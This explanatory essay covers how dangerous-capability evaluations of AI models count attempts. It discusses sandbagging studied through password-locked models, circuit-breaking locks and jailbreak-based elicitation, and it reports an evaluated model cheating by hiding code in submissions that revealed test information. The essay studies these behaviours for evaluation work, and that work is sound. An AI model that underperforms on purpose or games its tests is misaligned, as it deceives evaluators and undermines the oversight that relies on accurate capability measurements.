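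Whether an unreadable answer should count as a failure depends on who would use it. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) tests models on programming contests and counts refusals, incomplete code and programs in the wrong language as failures, as contest judges would, but also analyses these cases separately. For a dangerous task, the same rule could hide a real ability. A scoring program might reject a working attack because the file has the wrong heading, which an attacker could correct in seconds. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities should therefore fix trivial formatting errors before scoring, unless those errors would also stop an attacker.

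On the conditional analysis, a refusal is not a try, but leaving refusals out of the count doesn't show what the model would have done in those runs. Testing a version of the model that refuses less is better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes testing a "helpful-only" variant, which had reduced safety training, on how well it could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. Anthropic found the variant more capable than Claude Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Claude Mythos 5.1. The variant has different parameters from the released model, so its score is good evidence about the released model only if the change in training affected little besides the refusals.

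### Weak prompts

A model that fails because of a poor prompt has usually tried, so the failure should stay in the count for that prompt, but evaluators should not treat the result as the model's best. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) mentions earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. An evaluator who happened to write that way would get real attempts but a misleadingly low score. She should record the results for each prompt separately, because a pooled success rate would not apply to any of the prompts.

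*Elicitation* means drawing out a model's best performance. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, excluding prompts that provide the capability themselves. In a test of translating French words, for example, the prompt can tell the model to act as a professional translator, but it can't include a French dictionary. If an evaluator doesn't know a suitable prompt that exists, she may record a hundred failures that look like honest attempts and never learn that a different opening sentence in the prompt would have changed the results.

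### Models locked with a password

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Such a failure can look exactly like one by a model that was trying, so the evaluator can't exclude it as she would a refusal. She has to change the model or its context and see whether its performance improves.

It is hard to know how well this works on an ordinary model, because nobody knows how much ability it is hiding. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem by hiding abilities themselves. They fine-tuned capable models of about 7 billion parameters, which means they trained them further on chosen examples. The models learned to give strong answers when a prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, usually the 1-billion-parameter Pythia-1B. The models therefore looked weak to anyone without the password, but the researchers could use it to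 find out how much ability there was to recover.

The weak model had first learned to imitate strong answers as well as it could, because otherwise it often made no meaningful attempt at the task. The locked model's failures therefore looked like attempts. The main tasks were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining bugs in programs, and answering multiple-choice questions on many subjects from the MMLU test.

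Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. Fine-tuning on good worked answers was very effective. On tasks that required long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the lost performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from and is easy to memorise.

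A model can't learn to program from a single worked solution, so most of the improvement must come from ability it already had.

The recovered ability also extended beyond the subjects demonstrated. Training on one branch of mathematics restored performance on the others, and demonstrations in one subject could unlock another even when the two had different passwords. But training on subjects outside the locked set did much less. So an evaluator who trains a model on harmless tasks, to avoid writing demonstrations of dangerous ones, may not unlock anything.

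The researchers tried prompting the models with worked examples, guesses at the password and simple jailbreaks, but only prompts containing something very close to the real password helped. An evaluator who relied on prompting would have confidently reported that these models were weak.

### Where fine-tuning fell short

Fine-tuning depended on good demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up performing better than Llama-7B but often far worse than they could with the password. More demonstrations of the same quality did not close the gap.

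Fine-tuning on good demonstrations could also fail if the model was unable to imitate them. On the task of explaining faulty programs, the model performed well below its level with the password, however many reference explanations the researchers used. The strong answers on this task had come from a model trained by trial and error, which had learned to answer in a way that scored better than imitating the references. When the demonstrations came from that model, fine-tuning recovered almost all of the performance. An evaluator of a real model can't get such demonstrations, because they come from the behaviour she is trying to find.

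Greenblatt and colleagues also considered an evaluator who has no good demonstrations but can tell when an answer is right. In one form of reinforcement learning they used, the model attempted 640 problems, a program marked the answers, and the researchers trained the model on the best 64 before starting again. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faults, provided that the locked model's initial visible behaviour was good enough. It worked less well on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which rarely finds a correct solution.

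Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the model sometimes produces. If one answer in a hundred is right, a round of 640 answers will contain about six right ones, and the training batch will consist of those six and about 58 wrong ones. If one in a thousand is right, most rounds will contain at most one right answer. When the researchers locked a model so that it produced random tokens, reinforcement learning failed because there was nothing to reinforce.

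These locks were artificial, and the models are small and old by current standards. A password is a simple rule to learn, whereas a real model might hide an ability for reasons that depend on context in complicated ways. The strong behaviour was also unusually easy to bring back because the researchers had just trained the model to produce it. To test whether the lock was too shallow, they trained models of 18 million parameters to be locked from the beginning. These needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards, but the number was still small.

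### A lock that is harder to undo

In 2025, other researchers repeated the experiment with a lock that was harder to undo. They used circuit-breaking, training that disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen inputs, and compared several ways of recovering the hidden ability. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction and on programming problems that required a full written solution.

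On the multiple-choice questions, many methods worked against an ordinary password lock, including putting worked examples in the prompt and *prefilling* (writing the first words of the model's answer for it). The circuit-broken models were somewhat harder to unlock, but combinations of methods still did quite well. Activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs, was not effective.

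The programming problems were much harder. For the circuit-broken models, only fine-tuning on the task and training the model not to refuse recovered the hidden ability. The researchers recommend fine-tuning where possible, and training against refusals where good demonstrations are unavailable. An evaluator with only a chat window can do neither, so the failures she collects are weaker evidence of inability than failures by a fine-tuned model.

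Prompting has worked on multiple-choice questions, although Greenblatt and colleagues found it useless. But they had deliberately trained their MMLU model to answer badly even when the prompt contained correct examples. How well a method works depends on the lock as well as the task, and nobody has designed the "lock" on a real model or knows how hard it is to overcome.

### Standing in for an attacker or an untrusted model

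A developer often wants to use failed runs as evidence that a model is safe to release, which requires an upper bound on what could happen after release. One way to argue for such a bound is to have testers stand in for the attackers, since the developer can't test every attacker. If the testers are at least as dangerous as the attackers and still can't get the model to do the task, the argument goes, the attackers can't either.

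Let *R*(*a*) be the highest level of danger that attackers *a* could reach with the model, and *R*(*b*) the level that the testers *b* reach. The argument assumes that

*R*(*b*) ≥ *R*(*a*)

If this holds, *R*(*a*) must be low whenever *R*(*b*) is low. If it doesn't, the test gives only a lower limit on the danger, as do the figures for *P*(*e*) in the ordering by effort. The argument therefore depends on how two groups of people compare, and additional runs can't establish that.

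A hundred full-time testers probably have more skill and time than all the lone terrorists who might use a model, and they can read the same published research on how to get more out of it. But they have less of both than all the people who might download and improve an open model. A failed test also limits what attackers can do only if conditions after release resemble those in the test. If people invent better tools a year later, the old bound no longer holds. A developer can repeat the test as tools improve and withdraw the model if necessary, but only if it has kept the weights secure instead of publishing them.

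The same argument can apply to a model that might be hiding its abilities. The developer fine-tunes a copy to do its best, and this copy takes the place of the untrusted original. Here, the comparison depends on several further assumptions:

- If the model would underperform on the final test, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
- The training penalises underperformance, which requires demonstrations or marking good enough to reveal it.
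- Training that penalises underperformance actually removes it.

Even the first assumption can fail by chance. Suppose a developer randomly splits ten tasks into five for training and five for the final test, and the model underperforms on only one of them, which checks whether it would secretly cooperate with other copies of itself. That task has a 50% chance of ending up in the final test. If it does, the training will never penalise the underperformance, and the fine-tuned copy might fail just as the original did.

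The second assumption becomes doubtful when a model is better than the people who write its demonstrations, or works differently from them. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent trained to copy the humans might lose a method that suits it. Greenblatt and colleagues had this problem with Llama-7B's demonstrations and with the reference explanations of faulty programs, neither of which was good enough to bring out the models' best performance. The third assumption failed for the model locked to produce random tokens. Its answers were marked wrong, but there were no right answers to reinforce, so training did not restore the hidden ability. A model might also resist training meant to draw out a capability.

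Developers can also look for indirect signs of sandbagging. A model might do worse than the trend from earlier models predicts, or fail easy problems while solving harder ones of the same kind. These signs are useful where progress is smooth, but some abilities appear suddenly or have no obvious order of difficulty, so developers would not know what performance to expect.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

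Cheating creates the opposite problem: a run can look like a success when the model hasn't done the task. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard agent set-up. In some runs, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests it would later have to pass.

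METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of a cheating run | What the treatment implies | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | The model tried the task and failed | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | The run was not a try | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | The model tried the task and succeeded | Over 270 hours | None given |

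The interval for the middle estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest estimate would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

The conditional analysis seems to support discarding the runs. A model that copies an answer from hidden source code isn't trying, in Harding and Sharadin's sense, to solve the problem, just as a model that copies a hint isn't trying to add.

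But discarding cheating runs, like discarding refusals, assumes that the model would have done as well in them as it did in the others. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheating runs. Discarding the four gives a success rate of 50%. If the model cheated only when it was stuck, it would have failed all four and its true rate is 30%. If it cheated to save time on problems it could easily solve, its true rate is 70%. The true rate could be anywhere between the rate that counts every cheating run as a failure and the rate that counts every one as a success.

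According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. Discarding the cheating runs best fits the conditional analysis, but it left no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. This is why it produced the least precise estimate, with a very wide interval.

METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. It relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

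Longer tests should help with the shortage of data. METR's November 2026 update added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But longer tasks don't settle how to score a model that cheats. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also write in the full title of METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

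The best remedy is to fix the bug and run the task again, so that the evaluator can observe the result instead of guessing it. She can also state more clearly which methods are forbidden. Either change creates a new context, so she should rerun the honest attempts as well as those in which the model cheated. In a test of hacking, she should first ask whether the model cheated at all. If it reaches a protected database through a flaw that the test's designers overlooked, the run should count as a success against that network, because a real attacker could do the same wherever a company has made that mistake.

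## What a limited number of attempts can show

Even if every run is a real attempt, ten runs give only a rough estimate of *p*. The April version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval for *p* of about 7% to 65%. The May version finished it in 6 of 10, which gives an interval of about 26% to 88%.

These are Clopper–Pearson intervals, introduced in 1934. The lower end is the value of *p* at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of three or more successes in ten attempts, and the upper end is the value at which it would have a 2.5% chance of three or fewer. With three independent attempts, an attacker would have a 19% chance of at least one success if *p* were at the lower end and a 96% chance if it were at the upper end.

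The two intervals overlap, so the April and May versions could have the same *p*. If they did, chance alone would split nine successes in 20 runs between them at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time. Estimating a *p* of 0.3 to within five percentage points would take about 320 runs, which would cost about $280,000 at Bowley's estimate of $880 per attempt.

### What a Bayesian estimate adds

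A Bayesian evaluator starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of *p* is before any runs, and updates it with the results. A uniform prior treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, it gives an average estimate of

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The estimate of *p* is 33% for the April version and 58% for the May version. The 95% credible intervals, which contain *p* with 95% probability given the prior, are 11% to 61% and 31% to 83%. The probability that the May version has the higher *p* is about 90%. This is consistent with the 37% figure, which is how often two equally good models would produce a gap this large by chance.

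*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) recommends replacing pass@k with Bayesian estimates of this kind. They ran 11 models 80 times on each question from four mathematics contests and measured how many runs per question the models' ranking took to settle. On two of the contests, the ranking settled after about 44 and 27 runs on average with the Bayesian method, compared with about 70 and 49 with pass@k. On the other two, the pass@k ranking often hadn't settled on the right order after 80 runs.

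But the "right" ranking here was the ranking by average success rate over all 80 runs. Pass@k can legitimately rank models differently because it rewards a model that solves many tasks occasionally. Hariri and colleagues also prove that, with a uniform prior, the Bayesian ranking is always identical to the ranking by average success rate. The faster convergence therefore comes from measuring average success instead of pass@k, and an evaluator could get it without Bayesian statistics. The Bayesian method's advantage is that it measures uncertainty, even when runs are few. It also allows more than two outcomes, so an evaluator can estimate the rates of refusals and formatting errors alongside the success rate.

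Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap. For two equally wide 95% intervals, this rule requires about 99.7% confidence that one model is better. That standard is reasonable for a public ranking but too strict for a warning. A developer should act on a 90% chance that a new version is better at taking over networks.

They also suggest using an older version's results as the prior for a newer one. With the April record as the prior, the estimate for the May version would fall from 58% to 45%. This would help if the two versions were nearly the same. If further training had made the model much more capable, the old results would pull the estimate in the wrong direction.

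### More runs or more tasks

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between running a few tasks many times and running many tasks a few times. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the uncertainty that comes from random variation between attempts from the uncertainty that comes from differences between tasks. Suppose an evaluator picks *M* tasks at random from a large population and makes *N* attempts at each. If τ² is the variance of *p* across tasks, the variance of her estimate of the average success rate is

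τ²/*M* + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]/(*MN*)

Here E[*p*(1 − *p*)] is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all tasks in the population. More attempts at the same tasks reduce the second term but not the first.

In an example that Milletarì and Kundu use, a model has a 20% chance of success on three-quarters of the tasks and an 80% chance on the rest, for an average of 35%. The formula then gives these standard errors, which measure how far off the estimate will typically be:

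| Tasks | Attempts at each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 9.1 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.8 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8.2 points |

A hundred runs on a hundred tasks give a better estimate of the average than 10,000 runs on ten tasks. This is a problem for cyber ranges, which are expensive to build, because more runs on The Last Ones can't make up for having only one network. The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample, and more runs can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

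A hierarchical model can use results on other tasks to improve the estimate for each one. In the example above, suppose the AI system fails a task ten times out of ten. The simple estimate of *p* is zero, but the best estimate is 0.2, because the population contains only tasks with a *p* of 0.2 or 0.8. A task with a *p* of 0.2 produces ten failures about 11% of the time, while one with a *p* of 0.8 almost never does. If the task were harder than anything in the population, this estimate would be too high.

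### When every attempt fails

If a model fails all *n* attempts, the evaluator can still calculate an upper limit for *p*. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest *p* that she can't rule out with 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation, which statisticians call the *rule of three*, works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. For ten failures it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. For larger numbers of failures, the two are almost identical.

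| Failures in a row | Largest *p* not ruled out | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts at that *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 5% |

An evaluator therefore needs about 3,000 failures, and no successes, to rule out a *p* above 0.001. But *p* could still be 0.001, which would give someone who made 1,000 attempts a 63% chance of at least one success. To be 95% confident that an attacker has no more than a 5% chance of succeeding, the evaluator needs about 58 times as many runs as the attacker will make. This is feasible for short questions but rarely for long attacks on a network.

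When every attempt fails, a Bayesian estimate of the success rate depends heavily on the prior. After ten failures, a uniform prior gives a posterior mean of 8.3%. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight on values near 0 and 1, gives 4.5%. After three successes in ten attempts, the two priors give 33% and 32%, so the choice of prior hardly matters.

The rule of three also requires independent attempts and applies only to the context the evaluator tested. If the model keeps returning to the same bad plan because it remembers its earlier attempts, a hundred failures may provide little more evidence than one. The upper limit on *p* also depends on how many tokens the model can use. AISI reports that no model it tested could complete The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. A thousand failures at 10 million tokens would give a very low upper limit for *p* at 10 million,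 but would not limit *p* at 100 million.

### Why average failure falls slowly

Evaluators often can't afford as many attempts as an attacker might make, so they try to predict pass@k for a large *k* from a smaller number of runs. For a single task with a fixed *p*, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which falls exponentially. The average over many tasks can fall much more slowly. Suppose a benchmark has four tasks, with success probabilities of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The chance that every attempt fails is then:

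| Attempts | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.001 | *p* = 0.0001 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 81% |
| 100 | 0% | 37% | 90% | 99% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 37% | 90% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 37% | 9% |

The easier tasks soon stop contributing to the average, which then depends on the harder ones.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, use this to explain an apparent contradiction. On each of 128 mathematics problems from the experiments by Brown and colleagues, the chance that a Pythia model would fail every attempt fell exponentially with the number of attempts, *k*. Averaged over the problems, it fell roughly as a power law, in proportion to *k*^(−*b*) for some constant *b*. The same happened when other researchers repeatedly tried to jailbreak several leading models with 159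 harmful requests.

A power law appears when there are enough tasks with a very small *p*. Let *f*(*p*) be the density of success probabilities across tasks. The average chance that *k* attempts all fail is

*F*(*k*) = ∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^*k* *f*(*p*) d*p*

Suppose that near zero the density is proportional to a power of *p*:

*f*(*p*) ≈ *C* *p*^(*b*−1)

When *k* is large, (1 − *p*)^*k* is negligible unless *p* is small, and for small *p* it is close to e^(−*kp*). Only the part of the density near zero therefore matters. Substituting *u* = *kp*, so that *p* = *u*/*k* and d*p* = d*u*/*k*, gives

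*F*(*k*) ≈ ∫₀^∞ *C* (*u*/*k*)^(*b*−1) e^(−*u*) d*u*/*k* = *C* *k*^(−*b*) ∫₀^∞ *u*^(*b*−1) e^(−*u*) d*u*

The last integral doesn't depend on *k*. It is the gamma function Γ(*b*), so

*F*(*k*) ≈ *C* Γ(*b*) *k*^(−*b*)

If *b* is 1, the density is flat near zero, and doubling the number of attempts halves the failure rate. If *b* is 0.3, there are many more very hard tasks, and halving the failure rate requires multiplying the number of attempts by about ten. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the density near zero must have this form if average failure follows a power law for large *k*.

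One model in the jailbreaking experiments, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law. Its average failure rate fell faster because every request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no group of very hard ones. No finite benchmark can follow a power law indefinitely. Once *k* is large enough, the hardest solvable task accounts for most of the average failure rate, which then falls exponentially. If some tasks have a *p* of zero, the average levels off above zero instead.

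The power law therefore describes a collection of tasks, so an evaluator who knows *b* for a set of cyber challenges can't use it to predict what 1,000 attempts would achieve against a particular network.

### How far pass@k can be extrapolated

The simplest way to forecast is to plot the logarithm of the average failure rate against the logarithm of *k* and extend the line. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the success probabilities of the individual tasks and calculate pass@k from it. On artificial data with a known exponent *b*, this reduced the relative error in the estimate of *b* by about a factor of ten.

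The most important tasks are also the hardest to measure. If a model fails a task in all 100 attempts, the task's *p* could be 0.01, one in a million or zero. Schaeffer and colleagues know only how many tasks are in this group, so they have to use the distribution they fit to estimate how *p* varies within it.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises both kinds of forecast on statistical grounds and proposes a beta-binomial model. The model assumes that success probabilities follow a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to *p*^(α−1)(1 − *p*)^(β−1), and fits α and β to the number of successes on each task. Near zero, this density has the form derived above, with α in place of *b*. The paper also reports that predictions are more accurate when evaluators use more of their attempts on the harder problems.

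Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that *n* attempts per task generally determine pass@k only for *k* up to *n*, even with unlimited tasks. Pass@k depends on the average of (1 − *p*)^*k* across tasks, where *p* is the chance of solving a task in one attempt. This expression contains powers of *p* up to *p*^*k*, but the counts from *n* attempts determine the averages of these powers only up to *p*^*n*.

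Model A has a 10% chance of success on every task, while model B always succeeds on one task in ten and never on the others. Their pass@10 scores differ greatly, but an evaluator who allowed only one attempt at each task could never tell them apart, however many tasks she used. A second attempt at each task would quickly distinguish them.

Singh and Singh measured how much this matters in practice, using the 10,000 samples per problem that Brown and colleagues had released. They calculated what an evaluator could conclude from 16 attempts per problem, given an unlimited supply of similar problems. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH, the highest failure rate at *k* = 1,000 compatible with such data was over 2,600 times the lowest. The ratio was 183 for the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and only 1.5 in the most favourable of the four cases. With 64 attempts per problem, the range on MATH shrank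 to about 3%. A moderate increase in attempts per task can therefore make a forecast far more reliable, though these calculations leave out the uncertainty from having a limited number of tasks.

The beta-binomial model had mixed results on the same data. In three cases, its predicted failure rate at *k* = 1,000 was 4.5% to 29% above the top of the plausible range, so it somewhat underestimated what repeated attempts could achieve. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it underestimated the remaining failure rate by a factor of at least 85. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved one of the 127 problems in only 13 of 10,000 samples and every other problem in more than a fifth of them. A smooth curve fitted mostly to easy problems probably underestimates the effect of one very hard problem.

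Singh and Singh recommend separately reporting direct estimates of pass@k, the range compatible with the data, and any forecast that depends on an assumed distribution. They also give a simple range that requires only the number of unsolved tasks. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks ten times each and never solves 40 of them. With 95% confidence, its average failure rate after 1,000 attempts per task is between practically zero and 50%. The low end applies if all the tasks are equally hard, and the high end applies if extra attempts solve nothing.

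### Forecasting rare outputs

Other forecasts concern the variety of prompts a model will receive after release. A developer might test 1,000 prompts and see no harmful answer, while users will send millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of prompts to try to predict how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. They measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer to it will show a given behaviour. A test with only harmless answers can still be informative if some prompts had a higher chance than others of producing a harmful one.

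They convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

Statistical theory suggests that, under fairly general conditions, the score exceeded by one prompt in *n* rises linearly with ln *n*. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger *n*.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴ and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻³. A straight line in ψ means that each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here three-quarters. The forecast is therefore that one prompt in 10,000 has a probability of at least 10^(−2.25), or about 0.6%, and one in 100,000 has a probability of at least 10^(−1.69), or about 2%.

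To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. In the main test, they targeted one specific harmful answer, because calculating a model's probability of producing a given text takes little compute.

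The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. An alternative method, which assumed the scores followed a normal distribution, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

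In a smaller test that was closer to real misuse, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of information about the substance. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. The method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

These results are encouraging for predicting how a model will behave when it is released to many users who act like those in the test. They are weaker evidence about determined attackers, who change their prompts after failures. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers adapting in this way. Their largest forecasts also covered only about a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, far less than the increase from a small test to billions of requests. A forecast based on ten prompts can also change a lot if the evaluator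 draws a different ten.

The method is harder to apply to a long attack on a network. A huge number of different command sequences would succeed, so the probability of any one of them is far lower than the model's overall chance of success. Sampling whole attacks would require the runs the evaluator is trying to avoid.

### Tasks that no run completes

If a model never finishes a long task, an evaluator can still test it on parts of the task. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods for estimating *p* in such cases. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested both methods on tasks that models could finish, to compare the estimates with actual success rates.

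The first is the *milestone method*. The evaluator divides the task into stages and measures how often the model completes each one when it starts with the earlier stages already done. With *n* stages, the estimate is the product of these rates:

*p* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*_*n*

Suppose a task has four stages and the model completes each one 10% of the time. Its *p* is then 0.0001, so an evaluator would need 10,000 full runs on average to see one success. If she instead tests each stage 100 times, she will see about ten successes at each, and her estimate of *p* will typically be off by about 60%. If she used the same number of attempts on full runs, she would almost certainly see no successes in all 400.

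The method assumes that the model can succeed only by completing every stage in the chosen order. Højmark and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 on ten tasks, with 100 full runs of each task and 100 attempts at each stage. When a full run counted as a success only if the model passed every stage in order, the actual rate fell within the estimate's uncertainty range on nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer mattered, the models also succeeded by routes that the stages left out, so the estimates were too low on all ten tasks and the actual rate fell outside the range on seven.

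The second method, *expert best-of-N*, measures how much help a model needs. At each step, the model produces several possible continuations, and the evaluator sorts them from most to least probable. An expert goes down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress. If it is in position *i*, the method divides the estimate of *p* by *i*(*i* + 1), which is 2 for the first continuation, 6 for the second and 12 for the third.

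| Task | Actual success rate | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing and rerunning a script | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Working out who gave no present | 48% | 32% | 1.7% |
| Following clues through folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Calculating volumes of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 58% | 44% | 3% |

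Expert best-of-N gives very poor estimates because it treats steps that need no help as if the expert had helped. In the eight-stage doubling task, if the expert picks the first continuation at every stage, the estimate is 1/2⁸, or 0.4%, even though the model almost always succeeds. Adding a trivial step to any task would halve the estimate without changing the model's chance of success. Højmark and colleagues conclude that no general formula could convert this measure of help into a success rate.

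Both methods therefore underestimate a model's capability, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. The milestone method's average error was moderate, but on the script task, the only one with a success rate below 25%, its estimate was 30 times too low. That comparison rests on three successes in 100 runs. One task is also too few to show how large the error usually is when success is rare, which is when evaluators need the method.

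Milestones are most useful when a task has only one route to completion. They can also help an evaluator see where a model gets stuck on a task like The Last Ones. But the product of the stage rates isn't necessarily an upper limit on *p*, because a model might skip a stage or take a route the evaluator didn't think of.

Højmark and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that other sciences use to study rare events. In weighted ensemble sampling, which researchers developed to simulate molecules, the evaluator would start many runs and periodically copy those that had made the most progress. Each copy would carry a share of the original run's probability, so the copying would not inflate the estimate. Unlike the milestone method, this approach could count a success reached by an unexpected route. It would require saving and copying the entire state of a run, which is practical for a simulated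 network but usually impossible for a live one.

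## How evaluators count attempts when they test for dangerous capabilities

Developers usually test new models for dangerous capabilities before release and describe the results in a *system card*, a public report on a model's abilities and safety. Many also publish a safety framework, which sets the level of capability that would require stronger safeguards. A developer needs one rule for turning attempts into a score and another for deciding from the scores whether a model has reached that level. OpenAI's latest system card explains the scoring rules much more fully than the rules for making that decision.

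### Different counts in one system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses several scoring rules in its cyber tests alone. The most generous is for ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model makes five attempts to turn each flaw into a working attack. If any attempt runs the attacker's own code, the model gets full credit for that flaw. Otherwise, it gets credit for every milestone it reached in any attempt, even if no single attempt reached them all. Astra scored 100% under this rule. A model with a 20% chance of full success on each attempt would get full credit for about 67% of the flaws.

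ExploitGym, a set of 869 similar challenges, gives no credit for partial progress. To pass, the model has to run code on the target, and a second AI model has to confirm that the first one used the intended flaw. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The same attack can count as a success under one of these rules and a failure under another. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to run its code. OpenAI reports this as a sign that training data may have inflated the score. ExploitGym's judge would have rejected the attack. Rejecting it is right when testing whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, but the attack would still work against a company whose software has both flaws.

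OpenAI uses both pass@1 and pass@4 for SRE-Bench. The model must work out how 262 programs operate without seeing their source code, and meet six objectives to solve each one.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@4 if all programs were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 99.98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 96% |

More attempts helped Sol much less than expected from its average score. If both scores come from the same four attempts, about 70% of its failures were on programs it failed all four times.

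In another test, Sandbox Bench, the model has to break into 22 pieces of software, nearly all through previously unknown flaws. Astra succeeded on 10 and Sol on one. The card's description doesn't include the number of attempts they had at each target, so 10 out of 22 could be a pass@1 or a pass@k for some larger *k*.

When OpenAI tests Astra's safeguards, automated attackers try to talk the model into giving harmful help and adapt to its answers. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the *n* attacks allowed. The probability of passing is the defender's pass^k, with *k* = *n*, which equals one minus the attacker's pass@k. Using pass@k for dangerous skills and pass^k for safeguards is consistent, because in both cases a single success for the attacker is enough to do harm.

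### A threshold without a success rate

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches it if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

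The definition requires success against many systems but gives no success rate, number of attempts or budget. Read literally, it could cover a model that broke into each of those systems once in a thousand attempts.

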